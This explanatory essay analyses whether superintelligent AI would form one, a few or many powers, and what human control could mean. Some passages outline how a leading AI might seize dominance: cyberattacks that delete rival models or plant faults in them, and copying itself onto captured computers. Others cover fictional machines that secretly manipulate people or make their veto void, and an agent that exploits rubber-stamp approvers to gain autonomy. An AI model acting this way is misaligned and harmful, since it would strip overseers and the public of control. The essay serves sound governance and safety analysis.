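# One, few or many superintelligent machines, and whether humans stay in control

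## How many powers there are, and what it means for humans to be in control

A superintelligence is a machine system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. It would go well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people at most mental work. Superintelligence remains hypothetical, and Outlook India noted in *Beyond Human Intelligence* that there is no agreed technical threshold for its arrival. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have written a good deal about the post-human future that might follow, in which unmodified humans are no longer the most capable or most powerful beings.

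That literature addresses two questions that are easy to confuse: how many separate powers would stand at the top of such a world, and whether people would still direct what happens in it. The number of powers does not determine whether people are in control. A single machine could take its orders from an elected parliament, while a thousand competing machines could leave people with no say in anything.

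The word "superintelligence" has recently acquired a much looser meaning in American government documents. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* that the order defines the new term as covering the same systems as the old one. It may well therefore include software as simple as a spam filter. Writers on the long-run future use the word in its older, stricter sense.

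### One power at the top

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a term from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member, for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In Bostrom's definition, this agency can at least prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

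A singleton under that definition need not be a machine. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be one. So could a friendly superintelligent machine, if no one else were strong enough to thwart its plans, or a human mind that someone had copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world.

In Bostrom's account, a moral code could create a singleton without a ruler. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough agents have adopted it, and provided they can detect and punish breaches, an outsider does better by joining than by staying out, so the code spreads until everyone keeps it. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code prescribes enough to make world society pursue goals in a coordinated way.

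So one has to count top-level powers, not machines. A singleton may contain a huge variety of agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions while staying almost invisible in daily life. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which everyone would gain from general restraint but each party is tempted to cheat. This ability does not make a singleton good or bad, and Bostrom thought both kinds were possible.

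### A few powers, or very many

A multipolar world has several top-level powers, none of which can subdue all the others. Many writers distinguish only between one power and several. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, contrasts futures with one ultimate AGI with futures in which several coexist in a fairly stable balance. The European think tank CFG, in *The future of AI*, sorts its five scenarios partly by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI.

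The split groups together worlds that would work quite differently. Three great powers can watch one another and negotiate a treaty, but ten million small ones can't, because nobody speaks for them all. What happens then depends largely on which of them outcompete the rest, and a single small power can no more negotiate the outcome than a wheat farmer can negotiate the world price of wheat.

Koichi Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, the English version of a Japanese paper from 2018, offers a finer map with four outcomes:

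- In the singleton scenario, one machine intelligence improves itself until it holds a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world.
- In the multipolar scenario, such a lead remains technically possible, but treaties or other outside factors stall the machines before any of them gets there.
- In the ecosystem scenario, machine performance tops out too early for anyone to gain such a lead. Many agents come to depend on one another, and society depends on them as it does on the power grid, so nobody can switch the network off.
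- In the upper-bound scenario, machines of human design never learn to operate without human instructions.

Takahashi does not think physics makes the last of these inevitable. The human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, or about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. The thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physics therefore allows a machine to equal the brain, although going far past it on conventional computers would take a great deal of energy. In 2018, Takahashi considered it an open question whether engineers could build real autonomy at a realistic cost. Companies now sell software agents that plan and carry out whole tasks, which makes the upper-bound scenario look weaker.

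The multipolar and ecosystem scenarios are more alike than the list suggests. Takahashi remarks that one could treat a multipolar world as an ecosystem of superintelligences, except that one power might still break away and dominate. This difference matters to anyone who hopes that having several powers will protect people. No one is able to end the plurality in an ecosystem, but in a multipolar world it lasts only as long as politics, or deliberate limits on the resources the machines seek, preserve it.

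### For whose good

The number of rulers is a poor guide to how their subjects will fare. In the third book of the *Politics*, Aristotle therefore classified governments both by whether one person, a few or many rule and by whether they rule for the common good or for their own benefit. Misaki Inoue applies this scheme to three of the futures above in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026).

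| Who rules | For the common good | For the rulers' own good | AI future, in Inoue's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Kingship | Tyranny | Singleton |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy | Multipolar world |
| Many | Constitutional government | Democracy | Ecosystem |

Democracy is in the bad column because Aristotle used the word to mean rule by the poor in their own interest. Inoue puts "mob rule" beside "democracy" and notes that most modern theorists reject Aristotle's verdict.

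The outcome under a singleton depends on whether the machine is aligned, meaning that its aims match those of the people it should serve, here humanity as a whole. Inoue expects an aligned singleton to be something like a philosopher king, and a misaligned one to be a tyrant, possibly leading to human extinction. In the multipolar world, Inoue expects competition to push each power towards its own interest, producing an oligarchy. An aristocracy would require international coordination stronger than the nuclear non-proliferation treaties, which Inoue considers possible in theory but highly improbable. The ecosystem has the best prospects, because agents that need each other have reason to look after the whole. It could still decay if agents grabbed short-term gains or used up shared resources, or if one agent's errors cascaded through the network.

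Inoue prefers the ecosystem largely because of how the scenario is defined. The definition includes mutual dependence, and concern for the common good follows almost automatically from that. But AI systems could depend heavily on one another without depending on people at all. Takahashi stresses that people depend on the network and so cannot shut it down.

Aristotle himself doubted that the number of rulers was what mattered most. The rich happen to be few and the poor many, he observed, but rule by the rich would be oligarchy even if the rich were the majority. His scheme also doesn't separate being treated well from being in control. It counts both a good king and a good constitution as favourable, though the king's subjects have no remedy if he changes his mind. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, accepts a version of this point about machines in *People must remain in control of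 the future*, which says that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

### What "in control" can mean

People who talk about humans staying in control may have any of several arrangements in mind, and some of them involve no control whatever.

- People command the machines. A homeowner tells a builder what to build, watches the work and changes the plan halfway through.
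- People can veto what the machines do, or replace them. The residents of a block of flats leave its upkeep to a managing agent and dismiss the agent if the bills climb.
- The machines consult people. A town council holds a hearing about a new road, listens to the residents and then decides for itself.
- People are safe and rich but decide nothing. A house cat has food, warmth and a vet, and no vote on whether the family moves to another city.
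- The machines displace people. A family loses its rented home because the owner has sold the street to a developer, who need not bear the family any ill will. At the extreme, displacement means extinction.

Engineers have long used graded scales to describe how automated a single machine is. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), these scales began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. A common shorthand, used in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), distinguishes a human "in the loop", who makes the decision, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in.

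In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five roles for the user of an AI agent. They keep the agent's abilities and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) fixed and vary only how much the user does. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over any part of the work. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, and can pause the agent but not take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

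Feng and colleagues place the consultant above the approver in an office task because the consultant is more involved. The ordering changes for a civilisation, because political control depends on whether anyone has to obey the answer. A parliament that meets once a year and can dismiss the government has more control than a citizens' panel that meets every week and can only advise. Even a binding veto can weaken, though. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will approve whatever the agent proposes, and that an agent with aims contrary to the users' could exploit this to gain more autonomy.

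Their scale also assumes that a developer chooses the level of autonomy. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because developers can require even a very able agent to ask before each step. That is reasonable enough for today's products, but people disagree about whether anybody could impose such a requirement on a superintelligence, and whether the off switch would still work.

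Humans are fully in control if they can set the direction of events and reverse decisions. They can do this if they command the machines or have an effective veto. Being consulted is not enough unless the machines must heed what people say, and neither is living comfortably without making decisions. A lasting loss of control is usually called disempowerment, whether or not people go on to prosper. The loss may be hard to undo because people in command can hand over a task and take it back, but people whom machines merely look after cannot regain command on their own.

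### Whose control

"Humans are in control" would be true whether every adult voted on what the machines did or one general gave all the orders. Anyone making the claim therefore needs to specify whether they mean all people, one state, or a few individuals.

OpenAI writes of "humanity's control over its own future", but also of countries' growing stake in having the most capable systems and of companies' need to compete. These aims can conflict. If one state controlled the decisive machines, its citizens might have a great deal of control and everyone else very little. People in Peru would have about as much say in events under machines controlled by the United States as under machines that no human controlled. Control by a state would not guarantee control by its citizens, either. CFG expects that power may concentrate among the model developers, chip suppliers and data-centre owners who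 control the AI supply chain, who are a small number of people.

The same problem has a technical version. Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever issues the initial request to an agent, and this user may be another AI. If a rule requires a user to approve every consequential step, a chain of machines could therefore satisfy it without any person approving anything.

### What a human place could rest on

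If machines become better than people at nearly everything, there seem to be four possible reasons people would still have a place. More than one may apply in a given future.

The most direct basis for control is human power, meaning that people hold something the machines cannot take or do without, such as armed force, legal ownership that someone will enforce, or the electricity supply. Only this kind of control does not depend on the machines' continued consent. It is also hard to keep when the machines are cleverer than people, which is why OpenAI proposes evolving limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people.

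Humans can also be protected by their usefulness, if the machines or their owners look after them because they supply work, knowledge or goods that would cost more to get elsewhere. This protection lasts only as long as the machines or their owners need what people supply. Aristotle saw the same weakness in the rule of masters over slaves, where the master considers the slave's good only incidentally, because his own rule would end if the slave died.

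The machines' own values could protect people who were neither strong nor useful. Inoue's philosopher king and the house cat both depend on this. People would not have to do anything once the machines existed, but whoever shaped the machines' values would have to get them right beforehand, because people without power could not correct a mistake later.

Lastly, the machines may have reason to keep certain rules, whatever they feel about people. Bostrom describes a self-enforcing code in which each agent complies because the others reward compliance and punish breaches. Human law already protects the weak in this way. A frail widow keeps a field she could never defend, partly because a court that let a neighbour seize it would make everyone else's title less secure. For the machines' rules to protect people in the same way, they would have to recognise people as owners, and removing that status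 would have to leave the machines worse off. Bostrom's sketch leaves open whether it would.

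## How a lead turns into dominance, or fails to

Suppose several developers are building steadily better machines and one of them is a month ahead. That lead could make almost no difference, or it could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. The outcome depends on how much the machines improve in a month and how long the leader needs to turn better thinking into power over its rivals.

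The essay *Paths to singleton* classifies the ways one AI might end up in charge. It assumes that a singleton would last once established, while a multipolar world could still become a singleton. Staying multipolar would therefore require several powers to keep their balance indefinitely, because one successful bid for control would be permanent.

### Machines that build better machines

The usual story of a runaway leader relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one.

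Early accounts often imagined that each round of self-improvement would take hours or even seconds. Present methods are much slower because a big improvement usually requires training a new model, which takes months. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time. It can be seconds for changes to the software around a finished model, months for a better way of training one, and decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Ord expects the fast kinds of improvement to run out if the slow ones stall, since an AI that keeps rewriting the software around its model leaves the model itself unchanged.

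A one-month lead amounts to thirty generations if each generation of models takes a day. If each takes three months, the leader has the better model for one month in three and an equal one for the other two.

### What returns do to a head start

It also matters whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. A standard equation for this is

dC/dt = kCᵃ

where C is an AI's capability (say, the amount of research it can do in a day), k sets the pace and a sets the returns. If a is 1, doubling C doubles the rate of progress. If a is below 1, doubling C less than doubles it, and if a is above 1, it more than doubles it. Let the follower run exactly the same course one month behind, so that its capability today is the leader's of a month ago.

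| Returns | How capability grows | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1/2 | As the square of time | Shrinks towards 1. Starting from nothing, it is 1.19 after a year and 1.02 after 100 months |
| a = 1 | Exponentially | Stays constant. It is 2 if capability doubles every month and 1.06 if it doubles every year |
| a = 2 | Towards infinity at a fixed date | Explodes. It is 2 when the leader is one month from that date and 11 when it is a tenth of a month away |

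The last row follows from the solution for a = 2, C = 1/(k(T − t)), where T is the date at which capability would become infinite. When the leader is 0.1 months from its T, the follower is 1.1 months from its own, so the leader's capability is 1.1/0.1 = 11 times the follower's.

With a = 1/2, the gap shrinks as a proportion of capability, while the absolute difference keeps growing. In all three cases, the leader reaches any given level of capability exactly a month ahead. The proportional gap probably matters most in a drawn-out contest of strength. But if some particular ability were enough to disable every rival, a month's lead might be sufficient even with poor returns.

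Ord illustrates the explosive case with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AIs that do research keep doubling the speed of computers, and each doubling makes the AIs twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so speed in the model becomes infinite after four years. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects infinite capability, but the models may still describe part of the rise.

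Economists get the exponent from two opposing effects. In the version Ord describes, a = 1 + λ − β, where λ (at most 1) measures how much progress extra researchers add once they start duplicating one another's work, and β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Growth is explosive when λ is greater than β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a similar threshold for the returns to research in a richer model. Growth fades below the threshold, settles at a constant rate at the threshold, and accelerates above it.

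Ord's main addition is that no rate of improvement can produce the vertical climb if the generation time stays above some minimum, because capability would then rise in finite steps, with only finitely many before any given date. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced human researchers, continue exponentially at machine speed, and finally level off. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also calls sustained explosive growth a strong assumption. On Ord's path, the leader's best chance of dominance would come before growth levelled off, because a follower a month behind would reach the same plateau a month later. That chance could still be very good, because if machines made research ten times faster, a one-month lead would contain ten months of progress at the old pace.

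These ratios depend partly on the choice of units. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which they have improved exponentially. A leader could therefore hold a constant ratio over the follower on one scale while the ratio shrank towards 1 on another. The explosive case depends less on the units, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

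The model also assumes that neither party affects the other. *Paths to singleton* gives reasons why followers might do better than that. Secrets leak, and copying something known to work is easier than finding it. A leader may also earn most by renting out its AI, in which case a rich rival can use the best machine available to build its own. Research beyond a certain point may not be profitable until the economy has grown. The essay also says a leader could escape these pressures if it stopped maximising its income and devoted its AI entirely to improving itself.

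### From intelligence to power

A cleverer machine has to use its advantage before the others catch up. A cyberattack on rival developers looks like the quickest way to do this. The leader could delete a competitor's model, or plant small faults that spoil its next one without anyone noticing. A biological weapon might take weeks or months to prepare. Winning elections takes years, and buying up the world's computing power would probably also take longer than a lead of a few months.

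Much therefore depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether attacking takes fewer resources than defending in a given field. A defender who is only slightly behind can use a nearly equal machine to look for intrusions or design a vaccine, and does not have to work in secret. These advantages help in a close race, but much less against a leader who is thirty generations ahead.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle to one state dominating others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the worry that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart such plans, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to erase any advantage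 before its holder can use it. Rendall and colleagues think the outcome is very hard to predict, and compare the attempt to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

Even a leader who could win might prefer to trade. *Paths to singleton* argues that strong people don't take everything from weak ones because conquest takes a lot of resources and a victim's most valuable possession is often their own skill. Both reasons would be weaker for machines. A conquering AI could copy itself onto captured computers and use them about as well as their former owner did. In the essay's model, conquest is worthwhile when the expected value of the spoils exceeds what the same effort would have gained through self-improvement or trade. Potential victims can make the spoils less valuable by rigging their software or hardware to become useless on capture.

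Good defences stop a hostile machine from disabling its competitors, but they also stop a friendly machine from disabling a hostile one. Whether this is good for people depends on whether one dominant machine or several rivals would be more dangerous to them. The same question arises if the leader is a small group of people who command a machine.

### Ganging up on the leader

A leader who could beat any single rival can still lose to all of them together. Suppose the leader has 40% of the world's resources, three rivals have 20% each, and allies can add their strength together. The leader beats any one rival, draws against two and loses to all three by 60 to 40. Rivals who expect the leader to dominate them have good reason to combine, as players of strategy games habitually do, and as European states did against Louis XIV and Napoleon.

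Three equal rivals that together outweigh the leader by 60 to 40 may not have long to join forces against it. If the leader's resources double every month while the rivals' grow by half, the coalition is still ahead after one month, by 90 to 80, but behind after two, by 135 to 160. The coalition also needs all three members, though each would gain by letting the other two do the fighting. If the leader wins over just one of them at the start, the leader has the 60 to 40 majority. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a set of scenarios from 2025, the leading machine makes a deal with its main rival instead of fighting it.

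States also need to know which rival to fear before they can form a coalition against it. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides could both believe they were winning. A coalition might then form too late, or a frightened state might attack a leader who was not about to dominate anyone. States have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain decisive power. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that they would do so over superintelligence, since policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction and the leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's machines were improving explosively.

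One reply to the whole argument is that size may hamper machines less than it hampers empires. Large human organisations lose much of what they gain from scale because officials pursue their own interests and messages travel slowly. Copies of one AI might share the same goals and communicate at the speed of a computer network. *Paths to singleton* even assumes that agents with the same goals act as one agent. A leader made up of such copies could keep growing long after a human empire would have stalled. A coalition of machines could communicate just as fast, but its members would still have different goals, so the leader would probably benefit more than the coalition.

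### Settling space

A balance of power on Earth might not determine who controls the resources beyond it. Ord points out that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. If self-copying probes can reach the others, and if distance makes a settled star hard to conquer, whoever arrives first may keep what it finds. An AI could then end up with nearly all resources by preventing its rivals on Earth from launching probes, even if it otherwise left them alone.

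A head start in settling space lasts because both parties start from the same place, so a follower whose probes are no faster finds every star on its route already taken. This holds even though growth in space is slow. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a steady speed fills a volume proportional to the cube of time, which corresponds to a = 2/3 in the model above, and returns that low would normally make a head start fade.

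A follower with faster probes would change that. If the leader's probes travel at 50% of the speed of light and the follower's leave a year later at 51%, the follower's overtake after about 25 light years, in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light years across. A short head start would therefore give little advantage unless the leader also had the fastest probes or could stop others from launching. A launch ban might have to last for thousands of years, or far longer for distant galaxies, before the leader's settlements were secure, and an AI that could not already dominate its neighbours would struggle to enforce it.

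### How close the leading developers are

So far the race has been close. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

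Some of those changes may be noise. In Epoch's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, and the confidence interval around each score is more than 11 points wide. The seven weeks also measure how long a single model leads, so they understate how long a company stays ahead if it overtakes its own earlier model.

Competing models trail the leaders by months rather than years. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described this gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. In Epoch AI's comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put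 the open-weight lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which offer the quickest route to disabling a rival.

None of these leads looks close to decisive at today's pace, but all were measured while people still did or directed much of the research. If machines sped up progress tenfold, a seven-week lead would equal well over a year of progress at today's pace. Followers have also been able to rent the leader's models and study its published work. A developer that kept its best system to itself could pull away without appearing at the top of any public ranking.

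### Whether AI research feeds on itself yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the best recent attempt to measure the loop, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power for training, stopped growing. In their model, it would if the product of three elasticities exceeded 1. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%.

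- They put the return to research effort at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year.
- They put the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability at about 6.5, using a scale based on Epoch's index.
- The effect of capability on research effort is unknown, so they work out how large it would need to be.

For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15). To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scores 16 points higher, and by then Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that comes to about 9% a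 point, which is below the threshold, so the loop does not yet appear to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Another survey they cite puts the gain at twofold at most, which would give only about 4% a point. But the 9% is an average over 15 months, and they believe the effect is growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of those 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17% a point, above the threshold.

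The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing that number alone in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. Their "not yet" is a reasonable best guess, but the inputs are too rough to rule out the opposite answer.

Other evidence is mixed. In a test of research decisions that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But better algorithms may need ever more computing power before their benefits appear, and people can build new chips and power stations only so fast. The acceleration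 might also stay narrow, with AI improving fast at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and clearly, such as making code run faster, but slowly at messier ones. A leader with such uneven abilities might be very good at hacking but not especially good at diplomacy, which would leave it fewer routes to dominance.

The speed of AI progress doesn't show whether AI improvement has become a self-sustaining loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that money, chips and human effort can produce rapid progress without such a loop, and that a self-sustaining loop can start too slowly for anyone to notice. Ord proves that even measuring the loop's returns directly over any finite period cannot establish whether growth will explode, unless the shape of the curve is already known, because strong returns later can make up for weak ones now. He would still count an elasticity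 above 1 as some evidence of an explosion. He also suggests requiring the leading developers to report their generation times, since steadily shorter times would be a warning that a lead of a few weeks was about to become more valuable.

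## A single machine that governs for human benefit

The main argument for a single power at the top is that it could solve coordination problems. Bostrom lists four that independent powers might never solve.

The arms race is the most familiar problem that a single world power could avoid, since it would have no foreign rival to arm against. If two countries each spend a fifth of their income on weapons, they may end up no safer than if both had spent nothing. The money is lost even if they never go to war, and a war fought with future weapons might leave no survivors.

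A race to settle space could be wasteful in the same way. Settlers who pause to make good use of a star fall behind those who turn everything they find into more probes. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which settlers with no common authority burn up the resources they are competing for. The launches may take little energy, though. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small craft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. If so, most of the waste would come from what settlers did to stay ahead after they arrived.

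Bostrom argues that setting up a singleton early could limit extreme inequality. Otherwise, a state or person who gained a decisive technological lead could take enormous resources from everyone else, and might well form a singleton in the process. A singleton that people had already set up could share the gains more equally. This argument supports agreeing on a single power early, but it doesn't justify rule by whoever wins the race.

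The last problem is evolutionary competition, which favours whatever spreads fastest, even if that includes nothing people care about. A single power could change what succeeds, for example by limiting how many copies of itself a digital mind may make.

Rivals might solve some of these problems without a common ruler. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI could let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. A power that solved all four problems would need to enforce a few limits, but it wouldn't have to run the hospitals or tell anyone where to live. Engineers, philosophers and novelists have proposed designs that differ mainly in how much more the machine does, and so in how much people still decide.

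### Guardians with a narrow job

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises one of them, the gatekeeper, in which a superintelligence interferes only as much as necessary to stop anyone from building another. People have plenty of robots, all slightly less intelligent than humans, and can merge their own bodies with machines. They could hold elections, abolish elections or go to war, and the gatekeeper would not intervene. But technological progress stops for good, so a disease that only a superintelligence could cure stays incurable. The gatekeeper also does not address most of the items on Bostrom's list. It prevents a race to build superintelligence but not a nuclear war.

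In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the AI Nanny, a broader and temporary guardian. It would be only somewhat more intelligent than people and would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while helping to end disease and scarcity, and within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. The delay is meant to give people time to work out what they want from superintelligence.

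Goertzel gives people two checks on the Nanny. It should be very reluctant to do anything that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it should listen to thoughtful people who think it has misread its goals. Both checks rely on the machine's own judgement, because it predicts what the majority would oppose instead of holding a vote, and nobody can make it accept a criticism. When its term ends, power passes to another machine.

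Tegmark's protector god does much more than either, but in secret. It is nearly all-knowing and all-powerful, and it tries to maximize human happiness while preserving people's feeling that they control their own destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. They can have elections, a parliament and a free press without knowing whether the machine arranged the results. To stay hidden, it must allow some avoidable suffering, since people would notice if every cancer vanished overnight. They might object to this if they knew.

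### Machines that run the economy

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant computers called the Machines plan production in the world's four regions. Human officials keep their posts and can ignore the Machines' advice. Then small problems appear, such as a steel company producing too much, a canal falling behind schedule, and some workers losing their jobs. The head of the world government suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are disobeying instructions.

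The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines expected the disobedience and allowed for it. They caused the failures themselves, to remove their opponents from influential jobs without doing anyone much harm. Their highest rule is to protect humanity, and they have concluded that humanity would suffer without them. Since all four follow the same rule and act together, they count as one power in Bostrom's sense.

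The officials in the story have a veto that no longer has any effect. If a manager ignores an instruction, the Machines adjust their later instructions until the economy reaches the planned result. Calvin doesn't mind, because she thinks humanity was always at the mercy of economic forces and wars that it did not understand. She has a point about the broad course of history. But people have often removed governments and repealed laws, and under the Machines neither would change much.

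Iain M. Banks imagined a more attractive arrangement in his Culture novels (1987–2012). Superintelligent machines called Minds run the Culture's ships and artificial worlds. Nobody needs money or a job, and there are hardly any laws. People vote on public questions, and those who dislike the result can leave, as a whole faction does when the Culture goes to war with the Idiran empire. The machines still often get their way. In *The Player of Games* (1988), they manoeuvre a champion board-game player into a mission that helps bring down a foreign empire.

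The Culture is not strictly a singleton, since other civilisations of comparable strength exist nearby. Their presence makes the right to leave more valuable. Under a true singleton, people could move to another district, but they would still live under the same ruler.

### Tegmark's benevolent dictator

Tegmark describes in more detail what life might be like under a machine that rules openly. Its programmers give it the goal of discovering what a human utopia would be and then creating it. The machine studies human behaviour, brains and genes and concludes that people flourish in different ways, so it divides the Earth into sectors. One sector strictly enforces the rules of a religion, while others specialise in knowledge, pleasure or wildlife. Someone can spend a week learning the physics the machine has discovered, a weekend at parties and a few days on a beach in the wildlife sector.

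The machine's laws forbid people everywhere on Earth to harm others, make weapons, evade surveillance or try to create a rival superintelligence. Within those limits, each sector makes its own laws. The machine has eliminated disease, poverty, crime, addiction and hangovers in every sector.

People can therefore decide many things, including where to live, what to believe and how strictly their neighbours must behave, but they cannot change the worldwide bans, dismiss the machine or shape their collective destiny. According to Conn, most people approve of the machine, but Tegmark expects many to be dissatisfied. Some want to have as many children as they like. Others resent the surveillance, or want to make weapons or build their own superintelligences. Some regret choices they have made, or find that their lives feel hollow.

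A more generous machine could deal with some of these complaints but not all. It could hardly let everyone have unlimited children, because a population that doubles every 30 years grows about ten-billionfold in 1,000 years. Settling space would only postpone the problem, since the territory within reach would grow far more slowly than the population. The machine could watch people less, but then it might miss someone building a weapon. It could not let people set the direction of their civilisation, or reverse the machine's decisions, without giving up the dictatorship.

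### Working out what people would want

Tegmark's dictator has to decide for itself what human flourishing is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the goals of superintelligent machines, proposed a procedure for this in 2004 and called it coherent extrapolated volition. It starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. Suppose a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful machine that knew this would give him box B.

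Yudkowsky extends the idea from one man's mistake to all of humanity. The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were the people they hoped to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

Nobody votes under this procedure. The machine treats people's present opinions as evidence of what they would want on reflection, and it might overrule all of them. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the predicted outcome and accept or reject it, but not edit it. People might also get ordinary politics back, if that is what they would want.

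The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to letting a machine work out morality for itself. Bostrom argued that a machine's ethics should ideally improve on ours, just as ours have improved on the ethics of earlier times when people accepted slavery. Davis replied that he would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

A guardian machine built to enforce the morality of 1700 would have protected the slave trade for as long as it ran. Today's morality presumably contains mistakes too. MacAskill made this point in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, arguing that permanently locking in today's best guesses could preserve errors that nobody can yet see.

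Davis's preference makes more sense as a way to limit the worst case. People know what was wrong with the morality of 1700, and humanity survived it, but a machine's new morality might permit anything. Yudkowsky's procedure partly addresses this worry, because the machine has to reason from human wishes, but the result would still be very hard to check. If the machine announced that everyone would, on reflection, want to stop having children, people could not easily tell whether this was a moral discovery or a programming error.

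### Nobody left to correct a mistake

Bostrom's main objection to a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. Today, a badly run state may lose ground to competitors or be invaded, its citizens may emigrate, technology may arrive from abroad, and reformers can point to a better-run country. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. People living under a singleton would have no other country to compare theirs with.

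Suppose each power has a 10% chance of turning bad. With a single power, there is a 10% chance that everyone lives under a bad one. With ten powers that turn bad independently, the chance that all ten do is 1 in 10 billion, but the chance that at least one does is 65%. Ten powers are therefore much safer than one if a bad power harms only its own subjects, as the argument about correction assumes. They are more dangerous if a single bad power can destroy the rest, as Bostrom's arms-race argument assumes.

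Bostrom answers that a good singleton could deliberately maintain a variety of societies inside itself. Something like Tegmark's sectors would do this. People could leave a sector whose laws made them miserable, and its lawmakers could copy the laws of a happier one. But this tests only the laws sectors are free to vary. If the worldwide bans are wrong, or the machine has misunderstood human flourishing, every sector shares the mistake. A bad singleton would also have little reason to allow such variety.

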